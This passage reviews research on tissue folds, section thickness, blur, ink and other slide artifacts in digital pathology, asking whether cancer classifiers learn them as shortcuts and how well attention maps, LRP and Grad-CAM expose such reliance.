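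### Finding folds and taking them out

Kothari, Phan and Wang (2013) used TCGA slides of a kidney cancer and an ovarian cancer to test whether folds interfere with predicting a tumour's grade (*Eliminating tissue-fold artifacts in histopathological whole-slide images*). Their software detected folds in low-resolution images by colour and by whether the suspicious pixels were connected, according to *WSI Quality Control*, a summary by their own laboratory, MIBLab.

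The team then measured 461 features of each high-resolution image, with and without the folded areas. Folds significantly changed 53 of the features in the ovarian slides and 30 in the kidney slides. Models that predicted grade from the affected features improved by 5% for ovarian cancer and 1% for kidney cancer when the folded areas were excluded.

The improvement suggests that the folds were a nuisance artifact rather than a shortcut. The gain could understate the harm, because the software detected only 47% of the folded tissue in the ovarian slides and 55% in the kidney slides. But the team built its models from the features that folds affected, and a model using all 461 features might have gained less. The features were also hand-designed, so the result may not carry over to networks that learn their own.

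Fold detectors have since improved a great deal, at least on familiar tissue. Koparir and colleagues photographed 302 teaching slides from a veterinary faculty in Turkey and trained seven types of network to separate 1,228 images with folds from 899 without. When all the images from a slide were kept in either the training set or the test set, the best network classified 99.54% of images correctly.

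Results were much worse when the training set lacked the organ being tested. For the small intestine, a network trained on the other four organs recognised 98.59% of the folded images but only 24.34% of the clean ones, labelling the rest as folded. The intestine's lining has natural folds and finger-like projections, which may have misled the network. On an outside dataset, a network reached 89.63%.

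These false alarms could mislead a researcher studying whether folds are linked to a diagnosis. If the researcher used this detector to count folds by organ, the count for the intestine would be far too high. A tumour that changes the tissue's architecture could cause the same kind of error, and the researcher would then report a link between folds and cancer that the detector had created.

Koparir and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to map which parts of 29 images with folds had influenced the network. The maps overlapped poorly with folds that people had outlined (Dice score 0.24). This doesn't necessarily mean that the network relied on something else, because the researchers kept the most relevant 20% of each map. If a fold covered 5% of an image, even a map centred perfectly on it could score no more than 0.40.

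### Experiments that vary section thickness

Shah and colleagues isolated section thickness more carefully than a comparison of hospitals could. One technician cut blocks of normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, cutting each block twice at each thickness. The team stained all 256 slides in one batch and scanned them on one machine. Software outlined about 94.5 million nuclei.

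Thicker sections were darker, as the Beer–Lambert law predicts, and their nuclei had a more uniform texture. Contrast across the slide increased with thickness, apparently because thick sections tore and exposed bright glass next to dark tissue. At 10 micrometres, several overlapping layers of nuclei were visible.

The nuclei also appeared larger as thickness increased to 4 micrometres. This may be because a thin slice often contains only the edge of a nucleus, while a thicker one is more likely to include its widest part. For round nuclei 6 micrometres across, the average visible area would be about 78% of the widest cross-section in a 3-micrometre slice and 82% in a 5-micrometre slice, so the average nucleus would look about 5% larger in area in the thicker slice. Pathologists associate large, dark nuclei with cancer, so thickness alone can make healthy tissue look slightly more like a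 tumour.

Small differences in thickness may not matter much. When the researchers compared each thickness with 3 micrometres, contrast, nuclear brightness and nuclear texture differed significantly at 5 micrometres but not at 4. With only 16 patients, the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers also didn't run a diagnostic model, so the study shows only that thickness changes the measurements a model might use. Shah and colleagues expect thickness to affect finding a large area of cancer less than spotting dividing cells, which depends on fine detail.

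Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tested a prediction model on sections of different thickness. They used small cores of prostate cancer, arranged in rows on shared slides. They trained a simple classifier on tile features from H0-mini, a recent pathology foundation model, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. All the training sections were cut at the laboratory's standard thickness of 2.5 micrometres.

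| Section thickness | AUC, standard features | AUC, scanner-related features removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 micrometres | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| 1 micrometre | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| 10 micrometres | 0.582 | 0.596 |

Relapse is hard to predict from a small core, so even the standard AUC is modest. On thick sections, the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The sets of thin and thick sections were smaller than the standard set and didn't cover all the same patients, so differences between patients could explain some of the gap. Few laboratories would use 1 or 10 micrometre sections for diagnosis, but Shah and colleagues note that some methods for mapping gene activity in tissue require 10 micrometre sections.

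The last column comes from an attempt to make the classifier more robust. Witte and colleagues converted the foundation model's features into 3,840 more specific ones, found those that best distinguished two scanners, and set 3,500 of them to zero. This improved results slightly on thick sections but worsened them on thin ones. Features that distinguish the scanners evidently don't account for all the effects of thickness.

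Thickness was a nuisance in this experiment rather than a shortcut. Every section in the classifier's training set had the same nominal thickness, whether or not the cancer returned, so the classifier had no association between thickness and recurrence to learn.

### Blur and the detection of metastases

Kohlberger and colleagues at Google first trained a network, ConvFocus, to grade blur from 0 to 29. One pathologist took 8 to 16 hours per slide to outline and grade the blurred regions by hand, so they trained the network on sharp tiles that they had blurred by computer.

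The early versions graded almost every blurred tile from real slides as sharp. The researchers suspected that artificially blurring the training tiles had also removed the sensor's random noise and the faint grid left by JPEG compression, both of which remain in a real blurred scan. They added both back to the training tiles and compared each version's grades with the pathologist's. In the table, 1 means that a version ranked the tiles in the same order as the pathologist, and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated.

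| Training tiles | Leica scanner | Hamamatsu scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer blur | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| With noise added | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| With noise and JPEG traces added | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| With a more lens-like blur as well | 0.81 | 0.94 |

If the researchers' explanation is right, the failed versions had learned a shortcut. In training, every tile without a JPEG grid was blurred, so the network could recognise blur by the missing grid. This cue failed on real blurred scans, which have the grid. In other experiments that add artificial blur, a network may also respond to side effects of the software rather than to the blur.

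The team then tested LYNA, a network that detects breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, on 48 slides with tumour and 80 without. They grouped the tiles by ConvFocus grade and calculated the AUC for each group. The AUC fell steadily as blur increased. It also fell when they artificially blurred all the tiles by the same amount.

The two tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. Naturally blurred tiles might contain more fat or come from worse slides, so something other than blur could make them hard to classify. Artificial blur leaves the tissue unchanged but may not look like real blur. Because both tests showed the same trend, blur itself is very probably the cause.

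Neither test was suited to finding a shortcut, though. Within each group, the tumour and normal tiles were about equally blurred, so LYNA could not have used blur to tell them apart. The AUC for each group measures how much tissue information survives the blur.

The direction of individual errors is more informative. In one lymph node, LYNA labelled an entire blurred lane as free of tumour, right up to the lane's straight edge. A network that had learned to associate blur with normal tissue would make this error, but so would one that needed sharp nuclei to recognise cancer. Kohlberger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an algorithm made the opposite error, mistaking blurred germinal centres (normal clusters of immune cells) for metastases. Errors in both directions suggest lost detail more than a learned link between blur and one diagnosis, although they may come from different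 versions of the detector.

Newer networks seem to have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) blurred small images of cells and compared foundation models with compact networks trained for the task. Strong blur substantially reduced the performance of every model. The foundation models' advantage was mainly higher accuracy on sharp images, and they were not inherently more resistant to blur.

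### A stress test on prostate tiles

*Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) tested one network on a much wider range of artifacts. The network classifies prostate tiles about 150 micrometres wide as tumour, benign gland or other benign tissue, such as muscle and fat. It was trained on about 1.5 million tiles from TCGA slides, and its accuracy on slides from elsewhere had been above 98%.

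The researchers assembled six datasets from four sources. Each had 120,000 tiles, of which 50,000 showed tumour, 50,000 benign glands and 20,000 other tissue. One dataset came from the network's own training slides and served as a control. Three others came from the same 51 slides, digitised on different scanners. The researchers kept only the tiles that the network had classified correctly, altered each one digitally and had the network classify it again.

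The table gives the F1 scores for tumour detection, which all started at 1.0.

| Change to the tile | F1 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Flipping it | Above 0.98 |
| Rotating it at random | Above 0.976 |
| Greasy fingerprint on the slide | Below 0.98 |
| Elastic deformation, as from stretching during cutting | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Synthetic thread, with blur around it | As low as 0.92 |

An F1 score of 0.92 would mean 4,000 missed tumour tiles and 4,000 false alarms if the errors were split evenly, or about 7,400 missed tumour tiles if there were no false alarms. Dark spots, such as dust and scratches, also reduced performance more as their number increased, and the largest type reduced it most. Stray skin cells reduced it slightly.

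Because the test used only tiles the network had originally classified correctly, the score could only fall. Suppose a network classifies 98,000 of 100,000 tiles correctly, and a harmless change makes 1,000 correct answers wrong and 1,000 wrong answers correct. Its accuracy is still 98%, but a test of only the originally correct tiles would count the new mistakes, miss the corrections and show a loss of about 1%.

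The flips and rotations show roughly how large this effect is. A flipped tile contains exactly the same tissue, but the score still dropped by as much as 2%. The mildest elastic deformation lowered the score by no more than that, so it may have had little effect of its own. The loss from threads is too large to explain this way.

Even at the two mildest settings, which pathologists still considered tolerable, blur made the network miss tumour tiles. The blur came from a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Of 50,000 tumour tiles, the network missed 372 (0.7%) at the mildest setting and 2,476 (4.95%) at the next, and it missed more as the blur increased.

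The 0.7% loss at the mildest setting is odd, because the filter's "kernel", the square of pixels it averages, was only 1 pixel wide, and averaging a single pixel leaves it unchanged. Perhaps another step, such as saving the tile again, changed the image enough to cause the 372 misses. If so, about 0.7 percentage points of the loss at the next setting may not come from blur either. Or the reported width may actually be the filter's radius, in which case the mildest setting did blur the image. The paper doesn't explain the result.

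At the next setting, the filter was 3 pixels wide, or about 1.5 micrometres, and certainly had an effect. Even if 372 of the misses had another cause, more than 2,100 would remain. Some of those might be due to the loss of noise and compression traces. Kohlberger's team restored these, but Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues don't describe doing so.

Blur affected some tiles more than others. A pathologist examined the tiles that the network misclassified under a stronger blur, with a filter 7 pixels wide. The missed tumours tended to be well-differentiated cancers, which closely resemble normal glands, or tiles with only a gland or two of tumour. The false alarms included inflammation, debris inside glands, precancerous changes and retraction clefts. These clefts, which may themselves be an artifact, are more common around cancerous glands in the prostate, so the network may have relied on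 them more once blur had hidden the nuclei.

### Why the stress test suggests noise

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out why the altered tiles misled the network. The network's last image-processing layer produces several grids of numbers, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it influences the score for a class, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive values. These values show which areas of the tile supported that class.

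For threads, dark spots, fingerprints and stray skin cells, the maps generally didn't highlight the added object. The object covered features that the network had been using. With blur, the network still used roughly the same areas after its output changed from tumour to benign. Both patterns are what one would expect of noise. If the network had learned to treat threads as a sign of tumour, the map should have highlighted the thread when the network classified the image as tumour.

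With elastic deformation, by contrast, the highlighted areas moved as the distortion changed, and this artifact caused the most false alarms. The researchers conclude that it can create new features. Stretching a benign gland may give it a shape that resembles cancer. The error would then come from the tissue's altered appearance, not from a learned link between stretching and cancer.

The maps alone are too coarse to settle the question. The network's last layer divides the tile into an 8 by 8 grid of squares, each about 19 micrometres wide, so a map can't separate a thin thread from the cells beside it. The paper also uses just one tumour tile to illustrate its comparison of artifacts.

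The results for muscle, fat and other non-glandular tissue are stronger evidence. With every alteration except extreme JPEG compression, the network labelled at most 0.08% of these tiles as tumour. If it had strongly associated threads, dark spots or blur with tumour, adding them to muscle tiles should have produced far more false positives.

This reasoning doesn't exclude the opposite shortcut, in which the network learned that blur means benign. It would then also label muscle as benign, and this shortcut would also fit the finding that blur mostly caused missed tumours. Researchers could test overlaid objects such as threads by adding them to the empty margin of a tumour tile, where they cover no tissue. Any shift towards "benign" would then have to come from the object itself.

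The results also do not apply to folds, which the researchers left out because they are difficult to simulate. The network was trained on high-quality slides, which may have contained few artifacts of any kind. A network trained on poorer slides, with more blur in one class than the other, might behave differently.

### What would reveal a learned shortcut

To show convincingly that a classifier uses folds or blur as a shortcut, a study would first show that the artifact was more common in one class of the training slides, then change the artifact without changing the tissue. This is fairly easy for blur, because a laboratory can rescan the same glass slide at a different focus. Kohlberger and colleagues scanned one lymph node 21 times this way, in steps of 0.4 micrometres, though they used the scans to check ConvFocus and not a cancer detector. Folds are harder because a laboratory cannot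 flatten them after the slide is finished, but it could cut a neighbouring section from the block.

If the predictions shift towards the class that had more blur in training, a shortcut is likely but not certain, because lost detail can cause the same shift. Training a second network with blur equally common in both classes would help distinguish the two explanations. If the shift disappears, the first network had learned it from the association between blur and class. Researchers have trained networks with blur added to one class to test explanation methods, but these experiments show only that a network can learn such a shortcut.

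Sun and colleagues' prostate classifier is the closest to a natural example. Blur was among the concepts that contributed most to its predictions on the PANDA slides, and nobody had added the blur deliberately. This is direct evidence that a trained classifier used blur in its calculations. It may not have depended on blur much, since removing the artifact concepts and retraining the model barely lowered its AUC. A concept can also rank highly by adding about the same amount to every slide's score, which wouldn't help to separate the classes.

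The small fall in AUC could reflect a weak shortcut or chance variation between training runs. The test slides came from the same collection as the training slides, so any link between blur and cancer grade would have held in both. Testing the original model on sharper scans of the same biopsies would show whether its predictions depended on that link.

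## What attention maps and relevance maps show about artifact use

Researchers can map what contributed to a prediction using only the trained model and the existing scan, whereas rescanning a slide requires a laboratory and the original glass. Such maps are widely used to check multiple instance models, but Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* that hardly anyone has investigated whether the maps are valid.

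An attention map colours each tile by the weight the model gives it. A relevance map colours each tile or pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction. People often read attention maps as if they were relevance maps.

### What an attention weight measures

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced the design behind many attention maps in pathology. The feature extractor turns tile k into a list of numbers, hₖ. The model then combines the tiles into one list for the whole slide, z:

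z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)

aₖ is the attention weight of tile k. V is a grid of learned numbers that mixes the tile's features, and tanh maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. w, a list of learned numbers, combines these results into a raw score, sₖ. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing each by the slide's total makes the slide's weights add up to 1. A final layer, the classifier head, turns z into a prediction.

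Ilse and colleagues write that tiles responsible for a positive label should "ideally" get high attention weights. They acknowledge that the attention layer doesn't score tiles as a tile classifier would, and call its weights a proxy for such scores.

An invented slide with three tiles shows how poor the proxy can be. Each tile has two features, nuclear abnormality and amount of ink, so the inked tile is (0, 1), the tumour tile (1, 0) and the normal tile (0, 0). If the tiles' raw scores are 2, 1 and 0 in that order, their attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the inked tile would be by far the brightest on the map.

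The slide's list z is then (0.245, 0.665). Suppose the head multiplies nuclear abnormality by 4 and ink by another number, adds the two products and predicts "tumour" if the total is above zero. The table compares three possible heads.

| Multiplier for ink | Inked tile adds | Tumour tile adds | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.33 | +0.98 | 2.31 | Tumour |
| 0 | 0 | +0.98 | 0.98 | Tumour |
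| −2 | −1.33 | +0.98 | −0.35 | Benign |

All three models produce the same attention map, in which the inked tile has two-thirds of the weight. Ink counts towards a tumour in one model, counts against it in another, and adds nothing to the score in the third. The map shows only the attention weights, but the direction and size of a tile's contribution also depend on the tile's features and the classification head.

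The usual way of drawing the map discards more information. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for example, rescales the weights within each slide to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one slide has 10,000 tiles with weights between 0.00009 and 0.00011, and on another slide a single inked tile has a weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the top tile has the same colour on both slides, even though the model is nearly averaging the tiles on the first slide.

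*ReaMIL* (2026) adds that high-attention tiles can be redundant or partly spurious, and may not be enough on their own to reproduce the prediction. The other tiles may also be predictive.

### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score for a class and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance of every unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The parts add up to the original score, at least approximately, and under most rules a part can be negative. The finished map therefore breaks the score down into evidence for and against the class.

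*xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to multiple instance models by treating the attention weights as fixed multipliers when propagating relevance backward. For the three-tile slide, this would essentially reproduce the contributions in the table, so the inked tile would be red, neutral or blue depending on the head.

These contributions don't predict how the score would change if the inked tile were removed. Without it, the tumour tile's weight would rise to 0.731 and the total score to 2.92 under all three heads. The score would rise even in the model that counts ink as evidence of tumour, because the tumour tile is stronger evidence and would receive more of the weight.

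Grad-CAM, which Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues used on altered prostate tiles, gives a coarser map. It also omits evidence against the class because it keeps only positive values. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that the pooling step of a multiple instance model can weaken or distort the gradients that Grad-CAM needs.

Hense and colleagues tested whether the difference between attention and signed relevance matters in practice. They first used bags of handwritten digits in which some digits counted towards the label and others against it, so the correct ranking was known. They scored each method on how well it ranked supporting digits at the top and opposing ones at the bottom. Random ranking scored 0.42, attention 0.45 and LRP 0.91.

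On real slides, nobody knows which tiles the model used, so the researchers removed tiles in order, starting with the method's highest-ranked, and recorded how the prediction changed. If the ranking reflects what the model used, the prediction should drop sharply early on. The table gives the area under the curve of prediction against tiles removed for the attention model, where lower is better.

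| Task | Random order | Attention | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection in head and neck cancer | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Attention was clearly better than chance at finding metastases but barely better than chance at finding the tiles behind an HPV prediction. The test favors LRP because it scores methods on how well they rank tiles by support for the predicted class, which attention weights were not designed to measure. The comparison is still useful because people tend to read attention maps as if they showed this support.

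The model wrongly classified one HPV-positive slide as negative. The LRP map, which uses signed scores, showed evidence for infection along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. The attention map did not separate the two areas.

None of these tests involved an artifact. They show that LRP describes a model's use of tiles better than attention does. That is a reason to prefer LRP when looking for artifacts, but it doesn't prove that LRP will find them.

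### A coloured square in the corner

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used LRP to expose three faults in training data. Their networks classified images 200 pixels wide as cancerous or healthy, and the maps showed relevance for individual pixels.

Hägele and colleagues planted the fault most relevant here by replacing a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer image with a single colour close to that of stained tissue. The square took up 25 of 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some images. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy on the test set, which had the same squares. The relevance maps were concentrated on the corner, and the researchers say that a map of even one affected image is enough to reveal the problem.

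The map's resolution matters for an artifact this small. GoogLeNet, the network used, reduces such an image to a grid of squares roughly 30 pixels wide in its last layer. A Grad-CAM map at that resolution could have highlighted the corner but couldn't have separated the planted square from the cells around it.

Labelling caused another fault. In a breast cancer dataset of 2,116 images, each label described only the cell at the centre. A network trained on the unaltered images placed most of its relevance near the centre and sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. The researchers trained a second network on random crops 120 pixels wide, which always contained the labelled cell, but not always in the middle. Relevance then spread more evenly over the image, and the AUC improved by 5%.

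The researchers calculated that AUC from the maps, by checking whether cancer cells had more positive relevance than other labelled structures in seven large test tiles. So the correction helped the network locate cancer cells, but it didn't necessarily make 5% more diagnoses correct. The paper's abstract calls the gain a trend.

The third fault was a gap in the training data. When the researchers left dead tissue out of a melanoma training set, the network treated half of the dead regions they examined as evidence of cancer. A network trained with examples of dead tissue distinguished it from cancer.

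The researchers had created or already knew about all three faults. On two of five test tiles, the maps also showed the melanoma network giving small amounts of positive relevance to immune cells inside the tumour. The researchers had not arranged this, so it is a better example of discovery than the square. Immune cells are tissue, not an artifact, but they could become a shortcut if they usually accompany the tumour in the training images.

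The square was also easy to detect because it was always in the same corner, and averaging the maps of all the cancer images made that bright corner obvious. Pen marks and folds can lie anywhere, so averaging would smear them out. Hägele and colleagues name folds and tears as artifacts that could correlate with a class by chance, but they didn't test either.

### Text, blur and red lines on lymph node slides

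In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) added artifacts to whole-slide images and tested whether attention maps would highlight them. They trained attention models to recognise slides with metastases using CAMELYON16, a public collection of 399 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients.

The researchers altered tiles by writing the words "Clever Hans" at a random place and angle, blurring the tile, or drawing a red line between two random points to imitate a pen mark. They altered only slides with metastases, so each artifact predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared.

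In one series of experiments, the researchers added the artifact to every metastatic slide and varied the share of tiles they altered on each. In the other, they varied the share of metastatic slides with the artifact and altered half the tiles on each of those slides. They trained a model for each setting and tested it on slides altered in the same way. With a few small exceptions, the AUC rose as they added more of the artifact, so the models had evidently learned to use it.

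The paper says 60% of the slides have metastases and 40% don't. These figures look reversed, because Hense and colleagues count 160 metastatic slides among 400 in the same collection. If so, the AUCs are unaffected, but at most about 40% of the slides could carry an artifact.

The AUC generally rose less when only some of the metastatic slides had the artifact. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that a small amount of an artifact on every slide misleads a model more easily than a larger amount on a few. This is partly arithmetic, because the model must still rank the unmarked slides by their tissue. Suppose it does so with an AUC of 0.80 and classifies every marked slide as metastatic. If half of the metastatic slides are marked, the overall AUC can reach only 0.90. If all of them are marked, it can reach 1.0, even if the mark is on one tile in twenty.

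For anyone auditing an archive, this makes the number of affected slides in each class more important than the area that an artifact covers.

To judge the attention maps, the researchers ran each test slide through the model with and without the artifact. They kept only the slides whose predicted class changed, and calculated two measures from those:

- Confounder Robustness (CR) compares two shares on each slide, the share of altered tiles among the 20% with the most attention and the share among all tiles. CR is the proportion of slides on which the first share is larger.
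- Normalized Cross Correlation (NCC) compares the attention weights of the same tiles before and after the change. It is 1 if the pattern of attention stays the same and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

As the amount of artifact increased, CR rose and NCC fell, so attention shifted and tended to move towards the altered tiles. When few slides had the artifact, CR rose much less for blur and the red line than for the text, so the maps were least dependable for the two artifacts that occur on real slides.

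CR is a lenient measure, though. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles, 100 of which have a red line, and 30 of the 200 tiles with the most attention have the line. That share is 15%, compared with 10% overall, so the slide counts as a success, even though 170 of the highlighted tiles have no line and 70 of the tiles with a line aren't highlighted. Random attention would beat the overall share on roughly half of the slides, so a CR near 0.5 would not be evidence that the map highlights the artifact more than chance would.

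NCC has a different weakness, which is that it falls whenever attention changes, regardless of where it moves. It was particularly low for blur, and Albuquerque and colleagues suspect that blurred tiles gave the model less usable information and made the attention weights erratic.

Keeping only the slides whose prediction changed ensures that the artifact mattered on each one, but it leaves out slides on which the artifact strengthened a prediction without reversing it. With a cut-off of 0.5, a slide is kept if a red line raises its score from 0.45 to 0.55 but left out if the line raises it from 0.55 to 0.95, which is four times the effect. The measures may also be based on few slides. The standard test set has 129, of which perhaps 50 have metastases, and only some of those would change class.

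The same researchers tried a more realistic cue, variation in nuclear size, which is greater on slides with metastases. Removing tiles with large nuclei from the metastatic slides lowered the AUC more than removing the same number of tiles at random. They couldn't calculate CR or NCC for this experiment because both require the same tiles before and after the change.

### Where, but not what

If a map highlights a tile at the edge of a tumour and a pen line runs through that tile, the model may be using the line, the cells beside it or both. This ambiguity is likely to be common because pathologists put ink next to their findings.

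Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't necessarily show which part of a tile influenced a prediction. Hense and colleagues can stop the backward pass at the foundation model's features, which gives each tile a signed score but doesn't locate the relevance within it. Hägele and colleagues, who used simpler networks, continued the pass down to the pixels, which could distinguish a pen line from the cells. Even then, high relevance on blue ink doesn't show whether the model responded to the ink's colour, sharp edge or darkness.

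Maps also don't show how a model combines its evidence. For example, an inked tile might affect the prediction only if the slide also has a tile with suspicious nuclei. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) try to show such combinations by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable rules.

Breaking a highlighted tile's features into more specific ones can show what the model has encoded about it. *SCALE* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Sun and colleagues used on prostate biopsies. The autoencoder expands the 1,536 features that the foundation model UNI2-h produces for each tile into 12,288 candidate concepts, ideally including one specific to ink. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding the original features and the total activity of the concepts, so relatively few concepts are active in each tile.

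A pathologist still has to name the concepts. To avoid this step, *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, which can describe in words the patterns that separate two groups of patients. But its vocabulary would need to include artifacts, or the model might label a pen mark as a tissue it resembles.

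Few published studies seem to have found a real artifact with such methods. The clearest example is still the blur concept that Sun and colleagues found in their prostate classifier. An ordinary attention map could have highlighted the same tiles, but someone would have had to guess that blur was their common feature.

### Properties that are present in every tile

A map compares places within an image, so it works best for artifacts that affect only some places. In Albuquerque and colleagues' experiments, CR stops working if every tile is blurred, because the share of altered tiles is then 100% both among the highlighted tiles and among all tiles.

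Freezing and section thickness affect nearly every tile from a slide in the same way. *CaMIL* (Chen, Sun and Zhao, 2024) describes such slide-wide similarity as a general hazard of multiple instance learning. Tiles from one slide look alike because they share a scanner, a stain and a type of tissue, and a model can learn to separate slides by those superficial differences without finding any tumour.

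An attention map can completely fail to show that freezing affects the prediction. Suppose each tile of the three-tile slide has a third feature, equal to 1 on frozen sections and 0 on paraffin sections, and the attention layer ignores it. If the slide is frozen, every tile has the value 1, and because the attention weights add up to 1, the slide's list z also has a value of exactly 1 for freezing. If the head multiplies this by −3, as it might after training on an archive where most normal tissue is frozen, the score falls by 3. In the model that gives ink a multiplier of 0, the score drops from 0.98 to −2.02 and the prediction changes from tumour to benign, while the attention weights stay the same.

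A relevance map would change, but it could point to the wrong culprit. LRP would divide the −3 among the tiles in proportion to their weights:

| Tile | From nuclei | From freezing | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inked | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Tumour | +0.98 | −0.73 | +0.24 |
| Normal | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

On this map, the inked tile looks like strong evidence against a tumour, even though the model does not use ink. A viewer might well report an ink shortcut and miss the shortcut the model does use.

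Blur over a whole tile causes a similar difficulty, which is why Grad-CAM's maps of the prostate tiles changed little when blur changed the network's prediction.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, offer a partial solution, which is to map relevance by level of detail as well as by position. They studied a program that detects defects in manufactured objects by comparing their photographs with those of sound ones. A pixel map put most of the relevance on the defects, but some on the empty background for no obvious reason. The researchers then added a step that converts the image into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine grain, and back again. This doesn't change the prediction, but it lets LRP divide the score among frequencies as well as pixels. The unexplained relevance came mostly from the finest grain.

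To test whether that mattered, they shrank the photographs with a different method that smooths out fine grain. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the images were, if anything, better.

A relevance map that separates frequency bands might show that a pathology model depends on sharpness, since blur removes fine detail first. It would be less useful for detecting reliance on freezing, which leaves both large holes and smudged nuclei and so affects more than one band. Comparing the model's scores on frozen and paraffin slides is a simpler test for that than any map.

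### Artifacts that nobody expects

Hägele and colleagues argue that maps reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show, without needing a second labelled dataset. This is an advantage, since their network's 100% accuracy did not reveal its use of the square.

A person still has to recognise what the map highlights. Hägele's team knew about the square before they drew the maps. Sun and colleagues cite a paper on this problem by Adebayo, Muelly and others, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. A pathologist who sees relevance on a blue line will probably suspect ink, but may not notice when the highlighted tissue is slightly too thick, and may even find a biological reason for the relevance there.

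The best counterexample is from Kauffmann and colleagues, though it involves chest X-rays. They combined a large collection of scans from patients without COVID-19 with a smaller mixed collection, and trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%. They then used a variant of LRP that traces the similarity between two images' features to pairs of regions. For two COVID-19 scans, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. This helps explain why the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19 in the smaller collection.

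The analysis didn't require knowing where the scans came from or choosing a diagnostic task in advance. Not having to choose a task matters in pathology because many classifiers reuse features from a few foundation models and could all inherit the same fault. But printed text is among the easiest artifacts to recognise, so the example doesn't resolve the concern about thickness.

A map can also look convincing without reflecting what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a map can highlight a lesion even though altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction. Even a perfectly faithful map can come from a model that relies on a confounder. The study also found that the ranking of mapping methods can depend on how the researchers alter the image, which complicates checks of faithfulness.

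Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, treat the outputs of Grad-CAM and similar techniques as measurements that still need to be explained. They built a slide viewer in which a user can move a window across the tissue and check whether the model behaves as a proposed explanation predicts. The claim that the model uses a pen mark can then be tested, and the most direct test is to delete the mark.

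## Removing artifacts as a test and as a repair

A researcher may delete a pen mark and rerun the model to test whether the model relied on the mark, or just to get a better prediction. If accuracy falls, the deletion has failed as a repair, but the model was probably using the mark as a shortcut.

### Erasing, adding and retraining

Erasing an artifact from the test slides, without changing the trained model, shows whether the model's predictions depend on the artifact. Two of the invented models from earlier serve as examples. One labels every inked slide a tumour and classifies the rest by their tissue, with 80% accuracy. The other labels every blurred slide benign and classifies sharp slides with 90% accuracy. The table shows the effect of perfectly removing the ink or blur from the original test sets of 500 tumour and 500 benign slides.

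| Artifact | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink, a shortcut | 81.8% | 80% | 30 | 12 |
| Blur, a nuisance | 86% | 90% | 5 | 45 |

Removing the ink lowers overall accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing the blur raises it. The drop is small because only 165 slides had ink. On those slides, accuracy falls from 91% to 80%, so a study should report results for the affected slides separately.

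This contrast holds only where the artifact still predicts the label. At the imaginary hospital that mostly marks harmless lesions, erasing the ink would raise the same model's accuracy from 68.3% to 80%, and the shortcut would look like a nuisance. An artifact can also be both a shortcut and a nuisance. If thick ink hides some tumours and helps the model identify others, erasing it might correct 20 wrong predictions but introduce 20 new errors. Accuracy would stay the same even though 40 predictions had depended on the ink.

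Adding an artifact to clean slides shows that a model responds to it, but not that the model's original score depended on it, because a network may respond to a thread or a fingerprint that was absent from its training data. The result can also be ambiguous. With ink on every slide, the first hypothetical model classifies them all as tumour, and with blur on every slide, the second classifies them all as benign. Both have 50% accuracy, though only one has learned a false link. Placing the artifact on bare glass, as in the experiments that added labels for vision-language models, at least rules out the possibility that the model's response changed because tissue was hidden.

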